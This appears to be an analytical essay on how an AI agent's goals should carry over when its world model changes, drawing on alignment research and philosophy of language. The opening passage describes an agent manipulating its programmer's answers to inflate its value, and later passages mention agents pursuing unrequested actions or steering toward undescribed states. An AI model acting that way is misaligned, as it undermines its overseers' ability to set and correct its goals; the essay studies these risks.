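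The agent may be able to influence the answer. If it scores plans by what its interpreter will say afterwards, then persuading the programmer to answer "warm" makes X worth 1, more than the 0.88 from an honest answer. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) describes how this conflict between learning future values and following current ones gives agents a motive to manipulate how they acquire values. The post *reward function learning the value function* compares the situation to looking up what is right on a list that the agent can edit.

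In this example, the agent no longer benefits from the manipulation if it scores its plans by its present estimate. A steered answer contains no information and only leads the agent to choose X, which it still values at 0.8, so it prefers the honest answer. An agent with a fixed V never has an incentive to manipulate the answer, but it also can't correct a mistake in V.

In a related discussion, one contributor saw no reason to assume that the revisions will ever finish. The contributor compared the philosophical work people must do to combine values from two ontologies to logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that keeps improving without reaching a final answer. The current interpreter still defines a V at any given moment, but an agent that stored it would be storing a provisional version.

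### Scoring rules that are not averages

The equivalence also fails if the interpreter may answer "no description" and the agent responds with something other than a number. (If it responds with a number, whatever the number is, V is complete again.)

Suppose the agent rejects any plan with more than a 1% chance of an undescribed situation, and otherwise picks the plan most likely to keep the region warm. Let warm be worth 1, cold be worth 0, and an undescribed situation be worth d. The agent prefers certain cold to a plan with a 98% chance of warm and a 2% chance of an undescribed situation, which requires d to be below −49. It also prefers a plan with a 1% chance of warm, a 1% chance of an undescribed situation and a 98% chance of cold to certain cold, which requires d to be above −1. No value of d satisfies both, so no utility function on the new model reproduces this agent's choices.

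A worst-case rule has a similar effect. In the two-room example, an agent with no record could keep both perfect mappings and score each plan by whichever mapping makes it look worse. Going to either room then scores 0. Tossing a fair coin to choose a room scores 0.5, because each mapping gives the agent a 50% chance of ending up in the left room. The agent therefore strictly prefers the coin toss. No utility function on the rooms can produce this preference, because it would value the coin toss at the average of the two rooms, which can't be higher than both.

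This works only if the agent applies the worst case to whole plans. If it takes the worst case for each room separately, both rooms and the coin toss are worth 0, and V is an ordinary utility function again.

Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher in AI alignment theory, explained the appeal of the worst-case rule in a podcast interview, AXRP's *14 - Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022). Kosoy was discussing uncertainty about the environment, which the theory represents by a set of probability distributions. Averaging over the set in any way leads back to the ordinary Bayesian setting, where an agent generally has guarantees only if the true environment matches something in its prior. Under the worst-case rule, the agent is sure of at least its worst-case score if the truth lies anywhere in the set.

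The coin toss offers the same kind of guarantee about interpretation, because it gives a 50% chance of reaching the valued room whichever mapping is right. But the usefulness of this guarantee depends on the set of mappings. If the designer adds a mapping under which neither room is the left room, every plan scores 0 and the agent has no basis for choosing.

### Colthurst's staircase

Colthurst mainly objected that the composed function U(φ(x)) probably isn't what the designer wanted, even if φ is correct. For example, suppose the world is a line and the goal is to reach one end. The old model has positions 0 to 9, and U(x) = x. The new model has positions 0 to 99, and φ(x) is x/10 rounded down.

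The new utility function rises in steps. Positions 0 to 9 are worth 0, positions 10 to 19 are worth 1, and so on up to positions 90 to 99, which are worth 9. The agent would make a considerable effort to get from 89 to 90, but it is indifferent between 90 and 99. If moving carries any penalty, it will stop at 90, nine positions short of the end.

Keeping the old model doesn't help. Its ten positions don't distinguish 90 from 99, so an agent that translates its predictions with this φ calculates the same staircase. The staircase is a mistake if the programmer wanted the agent as far along the line as possible, but not if they wanted it anywhere in the last tenth. The old utility function is equally consistent with both goals.

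Colthurst's remedy was to define a prior over utility functions, a measure of how plausible each one is before the agent consults its old goal. The agent then picks the most plausible function for which the new positions corresponding to each old position have, on average, that old position's value. Colthurst suggested x/10 as the smooth function one would want, but it doesn't quite meet this condition. Positions 90 to 99, for instance, would average 9.45 instead of 9. Subtracting 0.45 from every value fixes this without changing any choices.

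The staircase meets the condition too, so the choice between them depends entirely on the prior. Colthurst proposed basing the prior on "meta-preferences" for functions that are smooth, symmetrical and simple. The result can then depend on how roughness is measured. If it is the sum of the squared jumps between neighbouring positions, the staircase scores 9 and the sloping line scores 0.99, so the prior favours the line. If the jumps are added up without squaring, the staircase scores 9 and the line 9.9, so the prior favours the staircase. Colthurst accepted that the designer is responsible for giving the agent good meta-preferences as well as a good goal.

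One reader replied that de Blanc's φ is stochastic, so the composed function doesn't have to jump. That is correct for most of the line. For example, if φ maps position 87 to old position 8 with probability 75% and to old position 9 with probability 25%, position 87 is worth 8.25, the same as on Colthurst's adjusted line.

The top of the line is harder because an average of old values can't exceed the highest old value, 9, whereas the adjusted line rises to 9.45. If the last ten positions must average 9, each must therefore be worth exactly 9, and the top step stays flat. A designer who gives up Colthurst's condition can choose a stochastic φ that values position x at x/11, which rises from 0 to 9.

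Likewise, any agent that scores new states by averaging old values can never rank a discovery above the best state its old model could describe. This is reassuring if the discovery is a strange new way to satisfy the goal's literal wording, but it also means that the agent can't recognise when a discovery really is better than any of those old states.

### Inferring the goal from past behaviour

Stuart Armstrong suggested that an agent could recover its goal by studying its own past. An agent might believe something like ancient Greek science and collect as many diamonds as it can. After it learns quantum physics, it no longer knows what a diamond is. It could replay its earlier behaviour and look for the utility function that, in a quantum world, would best explain what it did. Armstrong expected this at least to produce similar behaviour in similar circumstances, though the agent would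 now have far more knowledge and options.

This is a form of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers goals from behaviour. A commenter objected that the proposal only moves the difficulty, because the old agent's beliefs caused systematic errors, and explaining those errors probably requires describing its old ontology and how that ontology relates to the new goal. For example, if the agent collected quartz because it believed every clear crystal was diamond, a method that ignores this belief will infer that it valued quartz.

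Experiments support the objection. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) simulated a user who navigated a grid sensibly according to a false model of how the controls worked. A standard method that assumed the user knew the real controls failed to learn the user's goals. The same method learned them accurately when Reddy and colleagues first estimated the user's false model from tasks with known goals. Estimating the goals and the model together worked better than chance but much worse than estimating the model first.

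An agent that has kept its old model doesn't need to estimate it. If the agent has deleted the model, it may be unable to reconstruct it from its past behaviour. Richens and colleagues show that an agent's world model can be recovered from its choices if those choices are nearly optimal according to that model, but the method needs choices made under many different goals. An agent that has only ever wanted diamonds has records of its choices under just one goal. Reddy and colleagues point out that behaviour on a single task can also be explained by the absurd hypothesis that the agent believed every action would lead straight to its target.

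Even if we know exactly how an agent behaves in one environment, we may not be able to tell what it believes. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, where two models of the disease fit everything observed so far. The patients then take another drug that fixes their blood pressure. Under one model, the first treatment now succeeds 20% of the time and the second 80%. Under the other, the first succeeds 80% of the time and the second 40%. An observer therefore can't tell which treatment the AI will prefer.

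#### Many goals explain the same behaviour

Armstrong's proposal has a further difficulty even if the agent knows its old beliefs perfectly, because two goals can value its options identically until the world changes. Suppose a left button takes an agent to room G permanently, a right button takes it to room H permanently, and it always presses left. Each step into the future counts for 10% less than the step before. The agent's goal might give it 1 for pressing left, wherever the button leads. Or it might give −8 for pressing left and 1 for every later step in room G, which adds up to 9. Under either goal, left is worth 1 and right is worth 0. If someone then swaps the buttons' destinations, left is still worth 1 and right 0 under the first goal, but left is worth −8 and right 9 under the second.

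Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the general recipe for such alternatives. Take any reward r and any function h of the states, and define

$$r_h(s,a)=r(s,a)+\beta\sum_{s'}h(s')\,p(s'\mid s,a)-h(s)$$

where p gives the probability of each next state s′ and β is the weight on the next step. The new reward leads to the same behaviour as r under p, but not necessarily under other transition probabilities. (The buttons use β = 0.9, with h equal to −10 in room G and 0 elsewhere.) By a theorem in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), no amount of data on the same behaviour rules these alternatives out without further assumptions.

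Rawat and Rust also mention a trivial solution, which is to use the logarithms of an agent's action probabilities as the rewards. This fits the agent's behaviour perfectly. An agent that adopted these rewards as its goal would value doing what it used to do. That would satisfy Armstrong's modest expectation of similar behaviour in similar circumstances, but it wouldn't help the agent judge the options that quantum physics had opened up.

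Observing the agent in a second environment can remove much of the ambiguity. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that two environments with sufficiently different transition probabilities determine the rewards up to a constant. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) then examines which environments a learner should choose, since demonstrations are expensive. An agent that still has its old model could produce demonstrations easily by simulating what its old self would do after someone had swapped the buttons. But if it also has its old utility function, it could look up what its old self valued. The inference is more useful for an agent whose goal was never written down, such as one that learned its behaviour through training. Armstrong seems to have hoped to extend the old preferences to new situations, not just translate them. In a later interview, AXRP's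 *18 - Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), he placed changes of ontology at one end of a continuum that also includes visits to unfamiliar places, and the discussion allowed that an extrapolation may be clear or may branch.

Past judgements may be a better source than past actions. Lang and Forré show how to infer a person's values from ratings when one knows what the person believed about each item. In one example, an evaluator rates four blocks of code and overlooks a security flaw in one of them. A learner that assumes the evaluator saw the flaw will conclude that security flaws are worth exactly 0, while a learner that knows the evaluator missed it will conclude only that the ratings contain no information about flaws. Adding one block whose flaw the evaluator notices is enough to determine all the values, even though the evaluator still misses the first flaw. An agent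 with its old ratings and its old model could correct for its past misreadings in the same way, but only for features that its old self noticed at least once.

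## How does the agent classify something its old model never described?

An agent's old model can fail to fit a situation in several ways. The new model may split an old category, as when a diamond maximiser learns that some carbon atoms are heavier than others. Something may fall between old categories, as a chimpanzee does for an agent that values people. An old category, such as witches, may turn out to be empty. Or the agent may find something unlike anything in its old model.

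The result depends partly on which answers the interpreter can give. It may have to choose one old description, it may return probabilities for several, or it may also be able to decline to answer.

### Ducks, geese and swans

In *Second Thoughts on Paradigms*, Kuhn imagines a boy called Johnny walking through a zoo with his father. Johnny can already recognise birds, and his father points out a swan. Johnny then mistakes a goose for a swan and later a duck for a goose, and his father corrects him each time. By the end of the afternoon, Johnny can sort the birds as well as his father, although he may be unable to define a swan.

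According to Kuhn, Johnny has learned to see the birds as three clusters with empty space between them. An interpreter trained on labelled records works in much the same way. Kuhn was trying to model Johnny's kind of learning on a computer, which turned each stimulus into a point in a space where nearby points were similar, but someone had to tell the computer which stimuli belonged together.

Suppose an interpreter sorts geese from swans by neck length alone. Geese average 30 cm and swans 60 cm, each with a standard deviation of 5 cm, and the two are equally common. The third version below does not classify any bird whose neck length is more than 12.5 cm from both averages.

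| Neck length | Must choose | Returns probabilities | May decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58 cm | Swan | Nearly 100% swan | Swan |
| 47 cm | Swan | 92% swan | Declines |
| 45 cm | Either | 50% swan | Declines |
| 120 cm | Swan | Nearly 100% swan | Declines |

The last row is the most worrying. A bird with a 120 cm neck is unlike any swan on record, but it is even less like a goose, so the probabilities overwhelmingly favour "swan". These probabilities only show how well each available description fits relative to the others. To notice that none of them fits, the interpreter also has to check how far the bird is from the known cases.

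An agent that declines to classify birds outside the 12.5 cm limit would also leave out about one ordinary bird in 80. Kuhn describes the same trade-off. If Johnny draws tight boundaries around his clusters, the next obvious swan may fall outside them. If he draws wide ones, birds in the empty space between clusters get a name, and he loses the useful knowledge that swan-geese don't exist. With intermediate boundaries, a bird midway between two clusters has no name, and he may have to move the boundaries whenever he sees another swan.

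Kuhn thought Johnny would do better to rely on similarity and draw no boundaries. But this works only while the gap between swans and geese stays empty. If Johnny met a series of birds that bridged it, Kuhn says, he would need a definition to separate the two.

A designer could give the interpreter more measurements, but would then have to decide how much each one counts. In Kuhn's example, geese hiss and bite, but swans don't. A bird with a 47 cm neck that bites is a swan if neck length counts for more and a goose if behaviour does. Behaviour should probably count for more if the agent has to keep dangerous birds away from children, but that weighting comes from the purpose of the classification, not from the clusters.

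### Carbon-14 and other finer distinctions

The old model works best when the new one only splits an old category into subtypes. Carbon-14 forms the same bonds as carbon-12, so an interpreter should return "carbon" whether it must choose a category or may decline. If it returns probabilities, it should assign nearly all of the probability to "carbon".

The second and third can still go wrong. If the records include atomic weight and all come from carbon-12, the interpreter might return a probability of only 0.9 that a carbon-14 diamond counts as a diamond. The agent would then prefer 91 carbon-12 diamonds to 100 carbon-14 ones, and might use resources to separate isotopes when nobody had asked it to. An interpreter that declined to classify anything whenever the new model made an unfamiliar distinction would be useless, since a better model distinguishes almost everything more finely. It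 would decline to classify even a one-carat diamond grown from the carbon in living plants, because that diamond contains roughly ten billion carbon-14 atoms.

Some new distinctions do affect the old goal. The goal counts carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. Half of the carbon-14 in a diamond decays into nitrogen in about 5,700 years. In a diamond made entirely of carbon-14, only about one atom in 32 would still count by then, even if the crystal held together, because the atom and its four neighbours must all still be carbon. An agent that predicts with nuclear physics and evaluates with the old model would therefore choose carbon-12 for diamonds that have to last. It can do this without deciding whether carbon-14 is "really" carbon.

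A programmer might still have had a reason to want only carbon-12, and the old model can't express that preference. A cautious agent could make carbon-12 diamonds, which count as diamonds on either reading, and ask whether diamonds made with other carbon isotopes count too.

### Is a chimpanzee a person?

Something that falls between old kinds is harder to classify. Suppose the agent's goal is to save as many people as possible, and its old model treats people as basic objects without parts. The new model describes minds by their parts and abilities. A chimpanzee's brain has much the same architecture as a human one, but a smaller frontal cortex. Chimpanzees can plan and feel empathy, but they don't have a language in which phrases nest inside other phrases.

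The agent could know all of this and still not know whether to count a chimpanzee as a person. As with carbon-14, any rewritten definition would settle the question, even one written without chimpanzees in mind.

An agent might have to choose between saving ten chimpanzees and saving three people. If its interpreter must classify chimpanzees as either people or not people, the ten count as ten people or as none. If the interpreter instead gives a probability of 0.4 that a chimpanzee is a person, the ten count as four people, and the agent saves them. At 0.2 they count as two, and it saves the three people. More observations of chimpanzees needn't bring the probability closer to a correct value, because the agent isn't missing a fact about them. The probability determines how much a chimpanzee counts relative to a person, although nobody chose it for that purpose. An interpreter that leaves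 chimpanzees unclassified at least shows that there is a choice to make.

Declining to answer doesn't protect against a bad answer that the records clearly support. Pärnpuu points out that the word "person" once excluded slaves in some societies, and that it may one day include other primates. An interpreter trained on a slave-owning society's records would exclude slaves with great confidence, so it wouldn't decline.

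Technology can also produce such cases. Pärnpuu imagines a health-care agent that defines human beings as biological organisms with certain DNA and body parts. This definition works well enough until patients arrive with brain chips and fully functional artificial limbs. The agent would then conclude that removing the implants makes a patient more human.

### Kinds that turn out to be empty

Pärnpuu uses the term "warrantless goals" for goals that have no causal connection with success. One example is a system whose goal is to locate his sister, when he doesn't have one. Another is an agent meant to improve people's health whose builders judge it by how effectively it prays. The second example shows that the definition covers more than goals about empty kinds. Prayers exist and an interpreter can easily count them, so the mistake is in the goal.

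The sister is a real example of a kind with no members. An interpreter that must find a match will pick some woman who resembles the description. An interpreter that can return "there is no sister" gives the right answer, but the agent may keep looking for her. If the agent has no other goal, even a one-in-a-million chance that she exists will determine how it ranks its plans, just as a 0.1% chance of a classical universe did for the diamond maximiser.

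Whether a kind is empty can depend on the interpreter, as in the case of a machine whose goal is to kill witches. If the interpreter goes by the definition, people who cause disease by magic, there are none and the machine has nothing left to do. If it goes by samples, the people whom the community called witches, there are plenty and the machine goes on killing them. Going by samples gave the sensible answer for dephlogisticated air but gives a monstrous one here, so a designer can't simply use one method for every term.

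In Pärnpuu's version, the machine also measures its success by the level of disease, so it would eventually learn that killing witches has no effect. He is less sure how it would work out that the whole model rested on a false premise, since no law links the category of witches to the category of bacteria.

An empty kind does more damage when most of the agent's values depend on it. A participant in an online discussion of how to point an AI at human values imagined a belief system that justified almost everything by whether it made the ancestors happy. Somebody who stops believing that the ancestors are still around could respond in several ways:

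- give up every value that rested on ancestor worship;
- keep the same values without that justification;
- keep them with a more abstract idea of what it means to make the ancestors happy;
- keep most of them, but change those that ancestor worship had distorted.

The last option seems the most attractive, but it requires a judgement about which values were distorted, and the old model can't supply that. Suppose the old model's only states are "ancestors happy" and "ancestors unhappy", with nothing for "no ancestors". An interpreter that runs this model on the agent's observations would classify the ancestors as happy because the family had made its offerings. The agent would carry on as before, whether the interpreter had to choose one state or could return probabilities. An interpreter that declined to classify any state where the ancestors were missing would decline every state of the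 world, and the agent would have no basis for doing anything.

### Something wholly new

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kuhn came to think that some statements become possible only after a theory has introduced the terms for them, and that they are nonsense in the older vocabulary. An interpreter may not notice when it meets something that the older vocabulary can't express.

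Pärnpuu gives the example of a language-processing program whose world model represents only letters, and which then learns about punctuation. "You know what this is" and "You know what this is?" differ in meaning but have the same description in the old model because they contain the same letters. All three interpreters would return this description with complete confidence. Even the third would not decline, because every letter matches. The agent would value the statement and the question equally, and would remove all punctuation if that saved it any effort.

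Anything the old model leaves out entirely can disappear in this way. One check is to translate the old description back into the new model and see what is missing, as in de Blanc's round trip through the corridor. The check would show that both the question mark and the two extra neutrons in carbon-14 are missing, but someone would still have to decide whether either loss matters.

Pärnpuu thinks the agent should sometimes extend its goal to cover the addition, as with punctuation, and sometimes ignore it. His example of an addition to ignore is astrophysics, learned by an agent that promotes economic growth. He worries that the agent will stop driving people to work because one trip is worth practically nothing on a cosmic scale. This isn't quite right, because dividing the value of every plan by the same enormous number doesn't change how the plans rank. The discovery matters if it adds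 new plans, such as building factories on other planets, that outscore everything the agent could do in its own city.

To choose between the two responses, Pärnpuu suggests that the agent simulate whether each change makes its original goal more or less achievable. For example, using punctuation would make the program's texts more like human ones. But he acknowledges that this test requires a measure of success that the change itself doesn't affect. A program that compared only the letters of its texts with those of human texts would find no improvement.

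### Open texture

If the philosopher Friedrich Waismann was right, a designer can't prevent all this by defining the old terms more carefully. He argued in 1945 that no one can foresee every case when writing a definition. *Open Texture and Analyticity* (Shapiro and Roberts, 2019) says that a term has *open texture* if there could be an object for which neither the term's established use nor the facts about the world determine whether the term applies.

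Waismann's first example is an animal that someone finds next door. It looks like a cat and purrs when stroked, but it later grows to a gigantic size or can be revived from death. The person could call it a new species or a cat with extraordinary properties, and the way people have used the word "cat" doesn't settle which. Waismann makes the same point about gold, imagining a substance that passes every chemical test for gold but emits a new kind of radiation.

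He distinguishes open texture from vagueness, which more exact rules can remove. A designer can make "tall" precise by setting a minimum height, such as Shapiro and Roberts's 1.835 metres. This doesn't work for open texture because nobody knows in advance where the doubt will arise.

Shapiro and Roberts explain that cases often become hard to classify when something speakers took for granted stops being true. The word "mother" caused little trouble, apart from adoptive mothers and stepmothers, when the woman who produced the egg also carried the child. Now these can be different women, and a third may bring the child up. If an agent's goal is to notify a child's mother in an emergency, asking which of them is the "real" mother won't help, because the word developed in a world where the question hardly arose.

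According to *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture*, Waismann doesn't satisfactorily separate points about meaning from points about knowledge. The difference affects whether an agent should investigate. If the animal next door has a hidden property that would show whether it is a cat, the agent should look for it, and a probability can reasonably express its uncertainty. But if the meaning of "cat" doesn't settle the case, the agent could investigate forever without finding an answer.

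### The islanders and the aeroplane

*We Live Forwards but Understand Backwards* (Jackman 1999) adapts a case from the philosopher Mark Wilson's 1982 paper *Predicate Meets Property*. On an isolated island, all the flying things are birds and all the birds fly. The islanders call them "aves". They believe that only aves can fly and that all aves are living things, and they have never had to choose between the two beliefs.

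One islander, Edwin, first sees an aeroplane in the sky and calls it an ave without hesitation. When he later sees one land, he concludes that some aves aren't alive. But if he had first seen one on the ground, he would have been equally sure that it wasn't an ave. On seeing it take off, he would have concluded that some flying things aren't aves. In either case, Edwin thinks he is using the word as he always has.

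*Do Semantics Properties Involve the Future?* criticizes the conclusion Jackman draws from this case and adds a version in which the plane has already crashed. Edwin sees it from a distance and takes it for a house. When he finds that it isn't made of wood, he gives up his belief that all houses are. The paper also notes that when the flying plane lands and turns out not to be alive, Edwin might not know what to call it.

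The same thing could happen to an interpreter that adds its own labels to its records. Suppose two copies of an agent start with the same old model, the same records and the goal of having as many aves as possible. One plan would bring 20 more birds to the island, and another would bring 50 aeroplanes. The first copy sees an aeroplane in flight, labels it "ave", and labels later ones by their resemblance to it. It values the aeroplane plan at 50 and orders the aeroplanes. The second copy first sees an aeroplane on the ground and doesn't label it "ave", so it values the aeroplane plan at 0 and brings in the birds.

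Neither copy is wrong about aeroplanes or about how the islanders used the word. The old usage fits both answers. When the interpreter labelled the first aeroplane, it was making a decision about value, but it treated this as discovering a fact.

Jackman disagrees with part of this conclusion. He argues that later usage can settle what a word meant all along, so if the islanders come to apply "ave" to aeroplanes, then "ave" always meant "flying thing". He defends this only to those who already accept that past usage and other speakers help to fix what a person means. Wilson didn't go as far. According to Jackman, he thought the evidence for what a word covers should be limited to what one can reasonably extrapolate from the practice of the time.

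*Do Semantics Properties Involve the Future?* objects that if Edwin's understanding stayed the same, he must have had a stable belief that already left room for future events. A belief such as "water is whatever substance is in lakes and rivers" also leaves something to be filled in, but the substance is already there, whereas nothing on the island yet determines how Edwin will first see an aeroplane.

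An agent doesn't need to settle this dispute, because it has to act before the later usage exists. But building Jackman's view into an interpreter would be dangerous, because an agent that wanted many aves and could easily make aeroplanes would have a reason to fly one over the island before anyone saw one on the ground.

### Do natural kinds settle the answer in advance?

The main alternative is Putnam's account of reference, which the philosopher Saul Kripke largely shared. If a term such as "gold" covers whatever is of the same kind as the samples, science can discover what that kind is, and the answer was correct before anyone knew it. An agent could then treat unfamiliar cases as questions of fact. Its interpreter would contain an instruction such as "carbon is whatever these samples are made of", and the agent would use its new model to find out what they are made of.

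*Thoughts of Real Kinds* (2014) extends a related view to most common nouns. On this account, these nouns stand for natural units, which are more than sets of things with shared properties. If so, an old model's list of properties is only a rough guide to the kind, and an agent has a reason to consider more than that list.

This is the best hope for anyone who wants the interpreter to discover answers, and it works well for some terms. It also has some appeal for carbon-14, which has six protons, like every other carbon atom. But a sample belongs to many kinds at once, as Sankey pointed out, and nearly all the atoms in these samples also had six neutrons. Chemists sort atoms by their protons because protons determine how an atom bonds, but a physicist who wanted to know which nuclei decay would also have to count the neutrons.

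Shapiro and Roberts raise a broader version of this difficulty. How people classify things depends on what they want to do. For example, a cook groups tomatoes with lettuce, while a biologist groups them with oranges. Putnam agreed that importance depends on interests but gave priority to the interests of science. Shapiro and Roberts see no reason why scientific purposes should always decide what a word covers. They also ask how anyone can tell which words are supposed to name natural kinds, and whose intention counts. "Chair" and "house" don't seem to name natural kinds, and it is doubtful that "person" does in the sense that matters morally.

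The philosopher Joseph LaPorte argues that even scientific terms often don't settle whether they apply to new cases, and that speakers then refine the meaning, though they might think they are discovering it. In one of his examples, Chinese carvers had long used the word "jade" for one mineral, now called nephrite, when another, jadeite, began to arrive from Burma. They could tell that the stone was different, but they came to call it jade too. If the old samples had fixed what the word referred to, jadeite would have been false jade however much people liked it. If buyers had rejected it, we would probably now say that scientists had proved them right.

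LaPorte's reply shows that learning the chemistry may not be enough to classify a new case. An agent could know the exact composition of nephrite and jadeite and still have to decide whether to collect jadeite. Chemistry does settle some new cases, though. A newly discovered nugget with atomic number 79 is gold, and an interpreter that left it unclassified would be too cautious.

### Telling a decision from a discovery

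A designer can use the order effect that Wilson noticed to look for open cases. The designer trains several copies of the interpreter on the same old records, shows them the new cases in different orders, and compares the results. If the copies classify aeroplanes differently, the records didn't determine the classification. Matching results are weaker evidence that the records did, because all the copies might share a bias, such as giving too much weight to neck length.

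Asking the programmers doesn't avoid the problem, because their answer may depend on how the agent presents the case. If it shows them an aeroplane in flight and asks whether it is an ave, they may sincerely say yes, but if it shows them one in a hangar, they may just as sincerely say no. The agent should show them both views at once and explain which plans depend on the answer, so that they know they are making a choice.

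Often nobody has to choose yet between two readings of an old term. Jackman describes a real case in which naturalists gave the name "Grant's zebra" to a type found in Kenya around 1820, and a few years later gave the name "Chapman's zebra" to another type found in what is now Zimbabwe. The two types turned out to be one species, and they interbreed near the Zambezi River. If the naturalists had explored the Zambezi first, "Grant's zebra" would probably have come to mean the whole species. So in 1820 it was unsettled whether Grant's zebra has striped feet, because the Kenyan animals do and the Zimbabwean ones don't. But it was already true that Grant's zebra has stripes, whether the name means the Kenyan type or the whole species.

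An agent whose goal is to protect Grant's zebras can treat plans in the same way. A plan that protects 100 animals in Kenya beats one that protects 80 there, whichever reading is right, so the agent can go ahead. A plan that protects 200 animals in Zimbabwe counts as protecting either 200 Grant's zebras or none, depending on the reading. The agent needs a decision only in the second case, and it should record that decision separately from the old labels so that someone can reverse it.

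Shapiro and Roberts list three ways that human communities decide how a word applies to a new case. Speakers can rule the case in or out, give the word both a wider and a narrower sense, or coin new terms such as "gestational mother". Jackman compares the process to case law, in which each ruling limits later ones. In all of these, the community that uses the word decides what it covers. An agent that decides alone lacks that authority, and its decision takes effect as soon as it acts.

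An agent that coins a new term for an unfamiliar thing doesn't have to force it into an old category, but the old utility function assigns no value to the new category.

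## What value should an unclassified situation receive?

An agent that leaves something unclassified still has to compare plans that lead to it with plans that don't. Suppose a diamond maximiser has two plans. Plan A yields 40 diamonds for certain. Plan B yields 100 identical objects of an unfamiliar kind, and the interpreter gives them a weight of 0.3 on "diamond" and 0.7 on "no old description". In the old model, a diamond is worth 1 and everything else 0.

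### Five rules for one choice

If the agent assigns each object to the nearest old class, it ignores the 0.7 and counts all 100 as diamonds, because "diamond" is the only old description with any weight.

A fixed default gives the undescribed part a value of d per object, so plan B is worth 100 × (0.3 + 0.7d), or 30 + 70d. The agent prefers plan B once d is above 1/7. A default of 0.1 therefore leads to plan A and a default of 0.2 to plan B, though it is hard to see what could justify either number over the other.

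The agent could also assume the worst, which here means that none of the objects is a diamond.

If the agent can ask its designers, it doesn't have to score plan B yet. Suppose it thinks there is a 30% chance that they will count all the objects as diamonds and a 70% chance that they will count none. It can fall back on plan A if the answer is no, so the expected value of asking is 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 40 = 58 diamonds. That is 18 more than plan A alone, so the agent should be willing to give up as many as 18 diamonds to find out. The 30% is a prediction about the designers and needn't equal the interpreter's 0.3, because the old model's failure to describe an object is not evidence that the designers wouldn't want it.

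Finally, someone could extend the utility function to cover the new objects. If the designers wanted diamonds for drill bits and each object cuts half as well as a diamond, plan B is worth 50. If they wanted diamonds to sell and each object sells for a tenth as much, plan B is worth 10.

| Rule | Value of plan B | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Force the nearest old class | 100 | B |
| Fixed default of 0 | 30 | A |
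| Assume the worst | 0 | A |
| Ask the designers | 58, with A as a fallback | Ask |
| Extend by cutting power | 50 | B |
| Extend by resale price | 10 | A |

A designer who wants a cautious agent still has to decide what caution means. The agent misses out on 60 diamonds if it chooses A and the objects would have counted, and on 40 if it chooses B and they don't count. An agent that minimizes its largest possible regret will choose B, while an agent that assumes the worst will choose A.

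### No default is neutral

The zero point of a utility function is arbitrary, so a default value of 0 is not neutral. Suppose an agent's goal is to minimize damage, and every outcome in its old model has a value between −10 and −1. An unclassified situation with a value of 0 is then better than every outcome the old model can describe, and the agent will seek such situations out.

Suppose we now add 11 to every old value, so that they run from 1 to 10. This raises the expected utility of every fully described plan by 11, so the agent's preferences among those plans don't change. But the 0 given to undescribed situations is now lower than the value of the worst old outcome, so the agent will accept even that outcome to avoid an undescribed one.

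A default that moves with the old values, such as their average, avoids this problem. If the old model has two outcomes, worth −10 and −1, the average is −5.5. But if the model distinguishes nine varieties of the better outcome, all worth −1, the average rises to −1.9, although the agent's preferences haven't changed.

Another candidate is the value of the agent's present situation. An agent in a state worth −9 would then assign −9 to an undescribed situation. If repairs raised its own state to −2, it would assign −2 to that same situation. Before the repairs, the agent would prefer a described outcome worth −5 to the undescribed situation. Afterwards it would prefer the undescribed situation, although it had learned nothing new about either. This default is also an attitude to the unknown that somebody has to choose.

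### The decision theory of growing awareness

Economists and philosophers have studied the related question of how people should change their beliefs when they think of a new possibility. Ordinary Bayesian updating doesn't cover this case, because it only moves probability among possibilities they had already considered.

*Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2013) proposes that the old possibilities should keep their relative probabilities when a new one is discovered. One of its examples is Columbus, who could have foreseen sinking, turning back or reaching India, but not finding a new continent. Suppose he gave those three outcomes probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. If the new continent then gets a probability of 0.2, the others shrink proportionally, to 0.16, 0.24 and 0.4. The rule doesn't determine the new continent's probability. Karni and Vierø answer that ordinary Bayesianism doesn't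 determine starting probabilities either.

#### Splitting old states and adding new ones

In this theory, a state specifies what every available act would lead to. With two acts and two possible consequences, there are four states. If someone invents a third act, there are eight, because each old state splits in two according to what the new act would do. If someone instead discovers a third consequence, there are nine: the original four and five that nobody had considered. Carbon-14 is like the new act, since it divides a category the agent already had, while an object with no old description is more like the new consequence.

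When a state splits, the probabilities of its parts must add up to the probability of the whole. The nearest equivalent for values would be that the values of the parts, weighted by how common each part is, must average to the old value. This hardly constrains the value of a rare part. Suppose 99% of the diamonds an agent has handled are one type and 1% are another, and the old model gave all of them a value of 1. The agent could value the common type at 1.01 and the rare type at 0.01 and satisfy the condition exactly.

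The agent has even less guidance on how to value an added state. Karni and Vierø assume that a discovery doesn't change how a person ranks gambles over the old consequences, so the new utility function extends the old one. Columbus would still prefer India to the bottom of the sea, but he could rank the new continent above both, below both or anywhere in between.

#### A utility for "none of the above"

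People often know that they haven't thought of everything. *Awareness of Unawareness* (Karni and Vierø, 2014) represents this by adding the outcome "none of the above", with its own probability and utility. The utility is high for someone excited about the unknown and low for someone who fears it.

They illustrate this with a choice between the familiar route from Spain to India and an untried one to the west. Suppose arriving safely is worth 1 and sinking is worth 0. The familiar route has a 70% chance of a safe arrival and a 30% chance of sinking, so it is worth 0.7. The western route has a 50% chance of a safe arrival, a 10% chance of sinking and a 40% chance of an outcome nobody has imagined. If that outcome is worth u, the western route is worth 0.5 + 0.4u, which is more than 0.7 when u is above 0.5.

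A discovery can raise or lower the probability of "none of the above". Mapping a new region left fewer regions to find, but discovering the structure of DNA raised questions that nobody could have asked before. An agent that has just left a restricted environment should probably expect more surprises than it did before.

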